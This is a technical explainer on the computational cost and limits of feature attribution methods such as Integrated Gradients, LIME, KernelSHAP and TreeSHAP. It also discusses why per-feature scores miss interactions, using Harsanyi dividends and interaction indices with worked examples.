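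The simplest gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass per input, and occlusion needs one forward pass per feature, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, an open-source attribution library. Other methods repeat the calculation, so the total computing depends on how many repetitions the analyst chooses. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* defaults to 50 steps and OpenXAI's version to 20, while Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough. The LIME library makes 1,000 masked copies of an image, or 5,000 altered copies of a table row. For d features, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library uses 2d + 2,048 masked inputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, who introduced RISE in 2018, used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

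| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, LRP | 1 | 1 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, as far as the chosen layer | – |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | One baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 50 | Captum default |
| SmoothGrad | 50 | 50 | 50 noisy samples |
| Occlusion | 197 | 0 | 196 patches, masked one at a time |
| LIME, image | 1,000 | 0 | Library default |
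| KernelSHAP | 2,088 | 0 | Library default, 20 features, one baseline |
| LIME, table row | 5,000 | 0 | Library default |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 | Original experiments |

If each pass takes 10 milliseconds, a plain gradient takes 0.02 seconds, Integrated Gradients 1 second, LIME 10 seconds for an image and KernelSHAP about 21 seconds. Graphics processors can handle many inputs at once, so the actual wait is often shorter, but a larger batch needs more memory. Captum lets the analyst split the steps of Integrated Gradients into smaller batches that run one after another.

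The figure for KernelSHAP assumes a single baseline. If the analyst replaces masked features with values from a set of data points, the software runs the model on each masked input once per data point and averages the outputs. With 100 data points, 2,088 masked inputs require 208,800 model queries, which would take about 35 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarising the data as a few typical points. This saves time but changes the baseline and therefore the scores.

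With too few steps, Integrated Gradients fails the completeness check. For min(a + b, 1), suppose the analyst computes the gradient at one third, two thirds and the end of the path. The gradient for each feature is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other two, so each feature scores 1/3 and the total is 2/3 instead of 1. Captum can report this gap along with the scores. Google Cloud recommends starting with about 50 steps.

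### Exact Shapley values

An analyst who can only query a model must query it on every possible set of kept features to compute exact Shapley values. Each set's output has a non-zero weight in the formula and cannot be inferred from the outputs for other sets. With 20 features, there are about a million sets, which take 17 minutes at 1,000 queries per second. With 100 features, there are about 10^30 sets, which would take about 40 billion years even at a trillion queries per second.

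Going through every possible order of the features is even slower. Captum lists the number of queries as the number of features times its factorial, or about 5 × 10^19 for 20 features. Many orders share the same sets of features, so saving the output for each set reduces this to about a million queries.

Seeing inside the model might make it possible to compute Shapley values faster. Computer scientists consider an algorithm fast in principle if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as d² or d³. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that if the features are independent, a polynomial-time algorithm for Shapley values exists exactly when there is one for the model's average output over all inputs.

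One half of the proof uses completeness, the property that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average output. Anyone who has the scores and the prediction can therefore work out the average. For example, suppose a classifier with three yes/no features outputs 1 for five of the eight inputs and 0 for the others. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is 5/8, and the scores for an input with output 1 sum to 3/8. Subtracting 3/8 from 1 and multiplying by 8 gives 5, the number of inputs with output 1. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses this argument to show that computing the scores can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Problems at least this hard are called "#P-hard", and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them.

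The other half shows how to get the scores from averages. For yes/no features, the Shapley formula needs only the total output over all sets of each size, not the output for each set. Van den Broeck and colleagues raise the probability that each feature has its actual value, using a number z, and compute the model's average output under the new probabilities. If v(k) is the total for sets of size k and n is the number of features, then

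v(0) + z v(1) + z² v(2) + … + zⁿ v(n) = (1 + z)ⁿ × (average output for this z)

Repeating this for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 equations with n + 1 unknowns, which are easy to solve. So if the averages are easy to compute, the scores are too, even though there are 2^n sets.

The average output of a linear regression is easy to compute because it is the output for the average input. The average for a decision tree is also easy to compute, by multiplying the value at each leaf by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. For logistic regression, computing the average is #P-hard when the output is a probability, which the model gets by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. If the output is instead the logit, which is the weighted sum itself, the scores are as easy to compute as those of a linear regression.

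*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to other kinds of masking. The table summarises its results for common models.

| Model | Masked values from a baseline or other data points | Expected output given the kept features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, sum of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, otherwise hard |
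| Trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with a single baseline, the simplest case. But these results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) that people often solve theoretically hard optimisation problems in practice. For large networks, analysts normally estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly.

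### TreeSHAP

Decision trees remain one of the main types of model for tabular data, and a model usually adds together the outputs of many trees. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, computes Shapley values for these models by working through the trees instead of the sets of features.

A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with a fixed output. With one baseline, an input reaches a given leaf only if it keeps certain features and masks certain others. If r features must keep their actual values, l features must be masked and the leaf's output is c, the leaf contributes

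c × (r − 1)! × l! / (r + l)! to each feature that must be kept, and

−c × r! × (l − 1)! / (r + l)! to each feature that must be masked.

Adding these contributions over all the leaves gives the exact scores. For example, a tree can reproduce min(a + b, 1) for features that are 0 or 1. It first splits on a and outputs 1 if a is 1. Otherwise it splits on b and outputs 1 if b is 1 and 0 if not. Take the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The first leaf is reached only when a is kept, so it contributes 1 to the score of a. The second is reached only when b is kept and a is masked, so it contributes 1/2 to the score of b and −1/2 to the score of a. The third leaf outputs 0 and contributes nothing. The totals are (1/2, 1/2), as before.

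An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each at most six splits deep, has at most 64,000 leaves, however many features the data has. If the model adds up the trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so software can process each tree separately. This doesn't work if the model outputs only the class with the most votes, which is why voting makes the problem hard. An analyst can often avoid this difficulty by explaining the total score before the model turns it into a class.

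TreeSHAP's speed also depends on how features are masked. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that the 2020 algorithm did not always compute the expected output given the kept features, although it was described as doing so. They also proved that computing these values exactly from a dataset is #P-hard, even for a decision tree, so a corrected version could not be fast in every case. Marzouk and colleagues note that TreeSHAP typically replaces masked features with values from other data points, which avoids the problem but can produce unrealistic inputs, as in the example of 3a + 2b.

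Models that add up a separate term for each feature allow even simpler shortcuts. The release notes of an R package from ModelOriented describe a function that reads the scores from these terms and gives the same results as KernelSHAP but is "exponentially faster".

### Sampling error

For most other models, analysts estimate Shapley values from a random sample of sets or orders of features, so the scores depend partly on chance. For min(a + b, 1), the feature that comes first in a random order gets 1 and the other gets 0, while the true score of both is 1/2. With 25 random orders, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so the estimated score for a falls between 0.4 and 0.6 in most runs. Halving the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 orders, and halving it again takes 400.

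With 25 orders, the two features can never tie, because one of them must come first more often. The chart will always rank one above the other, although they are equally important, and a second run has an even chance of reversing the ranking. When an estimate uses few orders, small differences between features may be due to chance.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square-root pattern also holds for the upper limit on the error of a common method that estimates all the scores from one sample of sets. The limit on the variance, the average squared error, is inversely proportional to the number of sampled sets, so four times as many queries cut the variance limit to a quarter and the corresponding error limit to half.

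A completeness check cannot detect this kind of error in KernelSHAP, because the software forces the scores to have the right total. A better check is to run the method several times with different random samples and see how much the scores change. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Since version 0.47.0 of the SHAP library, KernelSHAP has also selected ten features for the regression by default, which leaves any others with scores of zero.

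### Cheaper estimates

Choosing the sets more carefully can reduce sampling error. In 2021, Covert and Lee proposed sampling sets in pairs, where the second set keeps exactly the features that the first masks. Every feature is then present in half of the sampled sets, so the estimate doesn't depend on which features happened to appear more often. The kernelshap software, described in *Kernel SHAP*, combines paired sampling with exact calculations for some of the sets. When there are eight features or fewer, it computes the exact values by default, which requires at most 256 sets. These improvements have few drawbacks, but high accuracy can still require many queries.

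To get more from each query, Thies and colleagues fit surrogate decision trees to the model's outputs on a sample of masked inputs and compute exact scores for the trees. They then use sampling to estimate scores for the difference between the model and the trees, and add these to the trees' scores as a correction. If the trees fit well, this difference is small and so is its sampling error. Without the correction, the scores describe the trees rather than the model. In their tests, the correction reliably improved scores for single features but sometimes made estimates of interactions worse. In one demonstration, they used 2,048 queries to explain SigLIP-2, a model that matches images with text.

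*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) does most of its computing in advance, by training a second network to predict the Shapley values for any input. Each training step picks an input and a random mask, and adjusts this network to reduce the error in KernelSHAP's weighted regression. This doesn't require computing the correct Shapley values beforehand. Once trained, the network explains a new input in a single forward pass.

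Training FastSHAP makes sense only if the analyst needs many explanations. If training takes 10 million queries and KernelSHAP takes 2,000 per explanation, FastSHAP starts to save computing after 5,000 explanations. The analyst also has to trust a second network's predictions, which may be poor for inputs unlike its training data, and retrain that network whenever the original model changes.

Coarser features reduce the computing any masking method needs, but they make the attributions less detailed. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The R version of LIME in tidymodels divides an image into 50 superpixels by default.

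An adaptive method can use more of its queries on the parts of the image that seem most important. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into two regions, estimates their scores, and keeps splitting the region with the highest score. Each split takes two queries. ShapBPT follows areas of similar colour, so it can usually outline an object in fewer splits than an existing tool in the SHAP library that cuts the image into rectangles.

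Rashid and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries and found that 100 were enough for ShapBPT to beat most of the other methods. However, some of their measures give higher scores to maps that match the outline of the object, which the model may not have used. When ShapBPT scores part of one region, its hierarchy makes it keep or mask other regions as whole blocks, so the results, called Owen values, can differ from Shapley values. Even with this restriction, if every region were split evenly, each additional level would require about four times as much computing.

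### Large language models

With large language models, a longer input increases both the number of features and the computation each query needs. Masking each token of a 10,000-token document in turn takes 10,000 queries of about 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. At one dollar per million tokens, one explanation would cost about 100 dollars. A document twice as long would cost four times as much. The cost may be lower if the software can reuse its computation for the text before the masked token in each query.

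Scoring sentences instead of tokens takes much less computing. If the document has 500 sentences, KernelSHAP's default is 3,048 queries, or about 30 million tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs even fewer queries to find which sentences in a document led to a model's answer. It removes random groups of sentences, measures how the probability of the original answer changes, and then fits a linear surrogate with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero.

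If only a few sentences matter, a small sample is enough to find them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good results with as few as 32 queries. For the 10,000-token document, that is at most 320,000 tokens, or 32 cents. The method can't identify individual words within a sentence, and it may work less well if an answer draws on many sentences at once. It can also underestimate the importance of sentences that repeat each other, much as occlusion does with "superb" and "delightful" in the film review.

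Gradient methods don't need a separate query per token, but they need a lot of memory for long inputs. When a model only produces an output, the software can discard most of a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs these values again, so the software has to store or recompute them.

Suppose a model has 80 layers and represents each token in each layer with 8,192 two-byte numbers. Storing these numbers takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for an input of 100,000 tokens, in addition to the memory needed for the model's weights. Storing only these numbers and recalculating the other intermediate values saves memory but adds roughly another forward pass. Integrated Gradients can run its 50 steps one at a time to save memory, but it still needs 50 times as many passes as a plain gradient.

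Many commercial language models are available only through an interface that returns outputs, so only masking methods can be used on them. If the interface returns text without the probability of a given answer, the analyst has to estimate that probability by submitting each masked input repeatedly. For an answer that appears about half the time, 100 repetitions give a standard error of 0.05. Thirty-two masked inputs then take 3,200 queries, and the noise in each estimate adds to the error from sampling the masks.

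## Why does one score per feature lose interactions?

More computation makes an attribution more precise, but even exact scores may not show how a model combines its features. Two functions can have identical scores and still respond quite differently to removing a feature.

### AND, OR, average and XOR

The table compares five functions of two features, a and b, which are each either 0 or 1. It uses the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). AND outputs 1 only if both features are 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one is 1, so on these inputs it equals min(a + b, 1). The average outputs (a + b)/2. XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 if exactly one feature is 1. The fifth function is a constant.

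| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Output with one feature masked | Output with both masked | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

AND, OR and the average all get Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2), but masking one feature lowers the output by 1 for AND, by 0 for OR and by 1/2 for the average. Suppose the output is a loan approval and the two features are a steady income and a large deposit. An applicant who has both and then loses the income will lose the loan under AND and keep it under OR, but the bar chart of Shapley values is the same in both cases. XOR gets (0, 0), the same as a constant function, although masking either feature changes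 its output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients needs functions that are defined between 0 and 1 as well as at the endpoints. The formulas ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR and a + b − 2ab for XOR give the right outputs at 0 and 1 and vary smoothly in between. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal t, so the derivative with respect to a is t for AND, 1 − t for OR and 1 − 2t for XOR. These derivatives average 1/2, 1/2 and 0 along the path, the same as the Shapley values.

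The plain gradient and occlusion both distinguish AND, OR, the average and XOR. The two methods give the same scores here because each formula is linear in each feature taken alone. But both give AND the same scores as a + b. The outputs at (1, 1) could distinguish them, since AND gives 1 and a + b gives 2, but a + b − 1 has the same output as AND and the same gradient, (1, 1). Both AND and a + b − 1 also fall to 0 when one feature is masked. They differ only when both features are masked, where AND gives 0 and a + b − 1 gives −1.

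LIME can distinguish the functions too. If the weight of a masked input halves with each masked feature, LIME scores each feature 2/3 for AND, 1/2 for the average, 1/3 for OR and −1/3 for XOR. However, LIME also scores each feature 2/3 for the additive function 2a/3 + 2b/3, the same as for AND.

A different baseline can hide an interaction completely. If the baseline for AND is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (0, 1). Feature a is already 1 in the baseline, so only b changes between the baseline and the input, and b gets all the credit. Feature a scores 0, although the output would be 0 without it.

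Masking features with values drawn from the data instead of a single baseline does not reveal interactions either. If all four possible inputs are equally likely, each feature's score is 3/8 for AND, 1/4 for the average, 1/8 for OR and −1/4 for XOR. Each score is half the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the average output, so any two functions that are symmetric in a and b and have the same values for these two outputs get the same scores. For example, the additive function 0.75(a + b) − 0.5 gets the same scores as AND because it has the same output at (1, 1) and the same average output.

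### Too few numbers

These coincidences arise because there are fewer scores than value function outputs. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes an attribution for d features as summarising the 2^d outputs of the value function in d quantities.

With two features, there are four outputs, one for each subset of features kept. The two Shapley values and the baseline output give only three numbers, so one quantity remains free. Raising the output with only a kept and the output with only b kept by the same amount leaves the Shapley values unchanged. AND, the average and OR therefore have the same Shapley values, although these two outputs are both 0 for AND, 1/2 for the average and 1 for OR. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 outputs and 21 known numbers, so 1,048,555 quantities remain free.

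This argument applies to every method whose scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs on masked inputs, including Shapley values, occlusion and RISE. In theory, a single score could encode many numbers in its decimal places, but it would then be unreadable as a bar on a chart.

For any list of Shapley values, there is an additive function with the same values. This function starts from the baseline output and adds each feature's score when that feature is kept. A reader therefore can't tell from the scores alone that a model has interactions.

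Changing the weights only changes which functions get the same scores. Il Idrissi and colleagues discuss the "Weber set", a family of complete attributions that average over the orders in which features can appear but may weight some orders more than others. Researchers have used unequal weights to reflect beliefs about which features cause which. If the order with a first has three quarters of the weight, the scores are (1/4, 3/4) for AND and (3/4, 1/4) for OR. AND and OR now get different scores, but AND gets the same scores as the additive function a/4 + 3b/4.

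### Harsanyi dividends

Harsanyi dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced for cooperative games in 1963, show where the information goes. The dividend of a set of features is the part of the output that appears only when all of them are present. For a single feature, it is the change from the baseline output when the analyst keeps that feature alone:

D(a) = v(a) − v(∅)

For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

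D(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

The general formula for a set S adds and subtracts the outputs for all the sets T inside it, including S itself and the empty set:

D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each dividend as an AND relationship between the features in the set. The dividends of all non-empty sets add up to the output minus the baseline output. If the analyst keeps only some features, the output is the baseline output plus the dividends of the non-empty sets whose features are all kept. The 2^d dividends therefore contain the same information as the 2^d outputs.

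The dividends tell apart the functions that Shapley values confuse:

| Function | D(a) | D(b) | D(a, b) | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The dividend for OR is negative because the two features are redundant. Either one alone produces the same output as both together.

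The last column follows a general rule. Shapley values split each dividend equally among the features in its set:

φ(i) = Σ D(S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

If the features are revealed in a random order, the dividend of a set enters the output when the last of its members appears. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets an equal share. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) takes this equal split as evidence that Shapley values are fair. But once the shares are added to a feature's own dividend, we can't separate them again. A score of 1/2 could be a feature's own effect, half of an interaction, or a larger effect that an interaction partly cancels.

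An interaction can also be split unequally among its features. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the "Harsanyi set", which contains all the attributions that divide each dividend among the features involved in fixed, non-negative shares. All of them are complete. Integrated Gradients can also produce unequal shares. For the function a²b, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), it gives (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

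In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) point out that a model with interactions has no unique additive explanation. They compared several methods and found that each distributed the interactions differently. They also cite a study by Orlenko and Moore that used simulated genetic data. The importance measures in that study identified the genes with the largest independent effects, but disagreed about genes that acted through interactions.

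### "Her acting never fails to impress"

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", so the scores don't capture the double negative.

An example with invented outputs from a sentiment model shows how this can happen. A positive output means a favourable review, and the other words stay in place throughout.

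| Words kept | Output | Dividend of this set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | – |
| "never" | −1 | −2 |
| "fails" | −2 | −3 |
| Both | 3 | 7 |

Each word alone makes the review less favourable, so both have negative dividends. Together they reverse the meaning, and the dividend of the pair is 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7. Shapley values give each word half of this:

"never": −2 + 3.5 = 1.5

"fails": −3 + 3.5 = 0.5

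The scores are complete, since 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 − 1. But deleting "never" lowers the output from 3 to −2, while a reader who sees two positive scores might expect it to fall only to 1.5 and leave the review favourable. Deleting "fails" instead lowers the output to −1, while the same reader would expect 2.5. Both predictions are off by 3.5, which is half the pair's dividend.

Other ways of sharing the 7 are just as complete. Giving all of it to "never" scores "never" at 5 and "fails" at −3, which might suit a reader who thinks of "never" as reversing "fails". Giving all of it to "fails" scores them at −2 and 4. The model's outputs give no reason to prefer any of these options, because the 7 belongs to the pair.

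Like the scores, dividends depend on how features are masked. The function 3a + 2b has no interaction if the masked values come from a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, b always equals 11 − 2a and the analyst infers the masked value from the kept one. The output is then 18 with neither feature and 17 in every other case, so the dividends are −1 for a, −1 for b and 1 for the pair. The additive function appears to have an interaction because a and b are correlated, and once one is known, the other adds no information.

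Il Idrissi and colleagues make a similar point with the function x + y + xy, where both features average zero. If the features are independent, each one's Shapley value is its own value plus half the product. If they are correlated and the analyst infers masked values from the kept feature, the Shapley values include extra terms that depend on the correlation. At x = 2 and y = 3, the pair's dividend is 6 for independent features and −2.5 for a correlation of 0.5. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the version with extra terms less faithful to the formula. They think the choice of value function matters more than how the dividends are shared, because no way of sharing them can correct a poorly chosen value function.

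### How large must the errors be?

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how badly one score per feature must fail. The paper studies networks whose predictions are sums of separate contributions, but its error measures work for any list of scores. The deletion error for a set of features is the difference between the actual drop in the output when the set is removed and the sum of the set's scores. The insertion error compares the same sum with the change in output when the set is added to an empty input. The total error is the sum over every possible set.

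They apply the deletion error to a product of d features that are each 0 or 1, which extends AND to d features, and the insertion error to a sum of two products that share a third of the features. They prove that finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Every linear program has a partner problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the total error.

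You et al. conjecture that this limit grows exponentially with the number of features. They solved the problem numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitted curves to the answers. In the fitted curves, each additional feature multiplies the growing part of the total by about 1.94 for deletion and 1.22 for insertion. They conclude that per-feature models are fundamentally unable to represent high-dimensional data. They attribute the difficulty to correlated features, although their theorems cover only products of features and involve no data distribution.

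The total error can grow exponentially with the number of features even while the average error per set shrinks, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

When a model multiplies d features that all equal 1, removing one or more of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. Complete, non-negative scores add up to 1. A random set contains each feature half the time, so the average drop predicted from its scores is 1/2, and the average deletion error is also about 1/2. This is true however the scores are divided and however many features there are.

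Scores of 2/d do better, although they add up to 2 and so are not complete. A typical random set contains about half of the features, so its scores add up to roughly 1, the correct drop. The average error is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.18 for 20 features and 0.08 for 100. For an even number of features, no other scores have a lower total error, because equal scores are at least as good as unequal ones by symmetry, and 2/d is the best equal score. For 20 features, the total error is 184,755, close to the fitted curve's prediction of about 185,000.

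However, the average error over all sets can be low even when errors are large on the deletions people care about most. The table compares three lists of scores for a product of 20 features.

| Score of each feature | Sum of scores | Error when removing one feature | Average error over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 (Shapley values, Integrated Gradients) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 (lowest average error) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
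| 1 (gradient, occlusion) | 20 | 0 | 9.0 |

Only 20 of the roughly one million sets contain a single feature, so they barely affect the average error. The scores with the lowest average error predict that removing one feature will lower the output by 0.1, when it actually lowers it by 1. Occlusion predicts this drop exactly, but it also predicts a drop of 20 for removing all the features.

The insertion error has the opposite weakness. You et al. proved that if every feature of a product gets a score of zero, the total insertion error is at most 1, because the output stays at 0 until every feature has been inserted. A blank heatmap therefore passes almost every insertion test. It also does well on their sum of two products, where its total error with 18 features is 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set.

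The calculations confirm that, for these simple functions, no list of per-feature scores correctly predicts the effect of every deletion or insertion. How much this matters depends on which features people are likely to remove. You et al. also proved that scoring groups of features can reduce both deletion and insertion errors to zero, with at most one group for each term of a polynomial.

### Tests on synthetic models

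In studies from 2021 and 2023, Carmichael and Scheirer tested popular methods on artificial models with known formulas. They build each model as a sum of terms that each use one or more features, such as x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁ (*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, 2021). The value of each term provides a ground truth, and the researchers can control how many features interact and in how many terms.

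Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, reported results for LIME, SHAP and three other methods on 2,000 such models. All five methods had larger errors on models with more features, more interactions and higher-order interactions. SHAP had the smallest errors. LIME seemed to improve on some measures as the number of features grew, but only because it had failed to explain many of the harder models, which left the easier ones in the average.

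These results don't directly measure the information that an attribution loses by splitting interactions. If a term uses two features, neither feature has a correct score of its own, so the researchers compared the sum of the two scores with the value of the term. In the example formula, x₁ and x₄ appear together, so a method could divide the credit between them in any way and still pass, as long as the two scores have the right sum.

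Exact Shapley values, with masked values drawn from the data, would always get these sums right. They give each term's contribution only to the features in that term, and completeness guarantees the total. SHAP's growing errors therefore probably come from estimating the values, since the researchers used KernelSHAP, which samples the sets of features. LIME has the further problem that it fits a linear function to a curved one. The studies are evidence that these tools, as used at the time, were less accurate on complicated models. The loss of interactions is a separate problem that would remain even if the estimates were perfect.

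### When one score per feature is enough

A summary can be correct even though it leaves things out. A city's average income, for example, is correct and useful although it doesn't measure inequality. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that people should see explanations in this way. Statistics reduce a large dataset to a few numbers, and SHAP and LIME do the same to a complicated function. On this view, a score of 1/2 for AND correctly answers a narrow question: how much does the output change on average when a feature is added at a random point in the order?

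Bordt and colleagues add that a statistic needs a clear link to a question people actually have, and they think feature attributions mostly lack one. The methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Researchers also often misread much simpler statistics, such as p-values. Reading the 1/2 as the effect of removing a feature is a similar mistake.

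The mistake does no harm if the model is additive, because all dividends of sets with two or more features are then zero. Each score is the feature's own dividend, and adding up the scores predicts the output for every masked input. If the model is nearly additive, the predictions are nearly right. For Shapley values, the error on any masked input is always smaller than the sum of the absolute values of the multi-feature dividends. Even in a model with strong interactions, the score of a feature that takes no part in them is exact.

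Whether a model is additive can depend on the output scale. Suppose two words each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. On the logit scale, the words don't interact, so two scores describe the model perfectly. On the probability scale, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word and to 0.98 with both, so the pair's dividend is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

The analyst can test for additivity by masking random sets of features and checking how well a sum of scores predicts the outputs. Kang and colleagues did this with 10,000 random masks per input and measured the share of the variation in the outputs that the scores explained. In their tests on language models with long inputs, a surrogate that included interactions reproduced the outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods with one score per feature. For the film review's invented outputs, even the best linear function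 of "never" and "fails" explains only 17 per cent of the variation.

Additive explanations may still be worth some loss of accuracy if people can use them better. Tan and colleagues found that explanations with interactions, such as decision trees, tended to match the model more closely. But in their user study, machine-learning practitioners did better on various tasks with additive explanations. The explanations covered whole models rather than single predictions, so the result may not apply to heatmaps.

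A model can also be far from additive even if few of its interactions matter. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) reports that in the networks tested, the dividends of most sets of features were close to zero and only a few were large. One large dividend is enough to make the scores misleading, as with "never fails", but reporting one extra number for that pair would correct them.

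## What does it take to score interactions directly?

Harsanyi dividends already give every set of features its own score, but reporting them alongside the attribution has two problems. First, the dividend of a pair uses only outputs with all the other features masked, so measuring the joint effect of "never" and "fails" in a film review means blanking out the rest of the review. Second, there are far too many sets to measure one at a time. Researchers have addressed the first problem by defining other scores, and the second by searching for the few interactions that matter.

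### Scores for pairs and larger sets

The Shapley interaction index averages over the other features instead of masking them all. For the pair a and b, the analyst picks a set T of other features and computes

v(T, a, b) − v(T, a) − v(T, b) + v(T)

This is the joint effect of a and b when the features in T are also present. The index is the average over all possible sets T, with each size of T counting equally. Kang and colleagues list formulas that connect this index and several others to the dividends. For a set S, the Shapley interaction index is

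I(S) = Σ D(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all sets T that contain S

For a single feature, the index equals the ordinary Shapley value. It is not complete, because the dividend of a large set counts towards the score of every smaller set inside it.

The Shapley-Taylor index is complete. The analyst chooses a maximum order, such as two for pairs. Sets below that order get only their own dividends, while sets at that order also get equal shares of the dividends of the larger sets that contain them. With a maximum order of two, single-feature scores therefore still come from nearly blank inputs, and the pair scores include all the interactions.

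Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed in 2023, extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. Its surrogate has a term for each set of features up to the maximum order, and the scores are the coefficients that best fit the model's outputs under KernelSHAP's weights. They are complete for the same reason KernelSHAP's scores are. A related index, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all masked inputs equally.

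Integrated Hessians uses gradients instead of masks and scores only pairs, by applying Integrated Gradients twice. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives feature a of the AND function ab a score of ab/2. This score depends on both features, so Integrated Gradients can be applied to it again to find how much of it is due to b. The result is ab/4, or 1/4 at the input (1, 1). The same calculation gives −1/4 for OR, 0 for the average and −1/2 for XOR. Integrated Hessians therefore distinguishes AND, OR and the average, which all get the same scores from Integrated Gradients at this input.

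The product abc shows how the definitions differ. With input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), the output is 1 if all three features are kept and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | The triple | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
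| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | – | 1 |

All of these scores are correct by their own definitions. Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative score, even though no feature lowers the output, because this makes the surrogate fit better. With one feature masked, the true output is 0. Faith-Shap's surrogate predicts 1/2 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/6, while the Shapley-Taylor scores of the remaining features and their pair add up to 1/3. A reader who sees an interaction score of 0.5 needs to know which index the analyst used and the largest group of features it scored.

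Integrated Hessians needs access to the network's weights. It also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network built from ReLU functions. The usual solution is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus, but then the scores describe a slightly different network. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns and used another curve instead.

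### Millions of candidates

An input with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Without further assumptions, a regression needs at least one model query per coefficient, so fitting a term for every set of five would take more than 75 million queries. At 1,000 queries per second, that is about 21 hours for one explanation.

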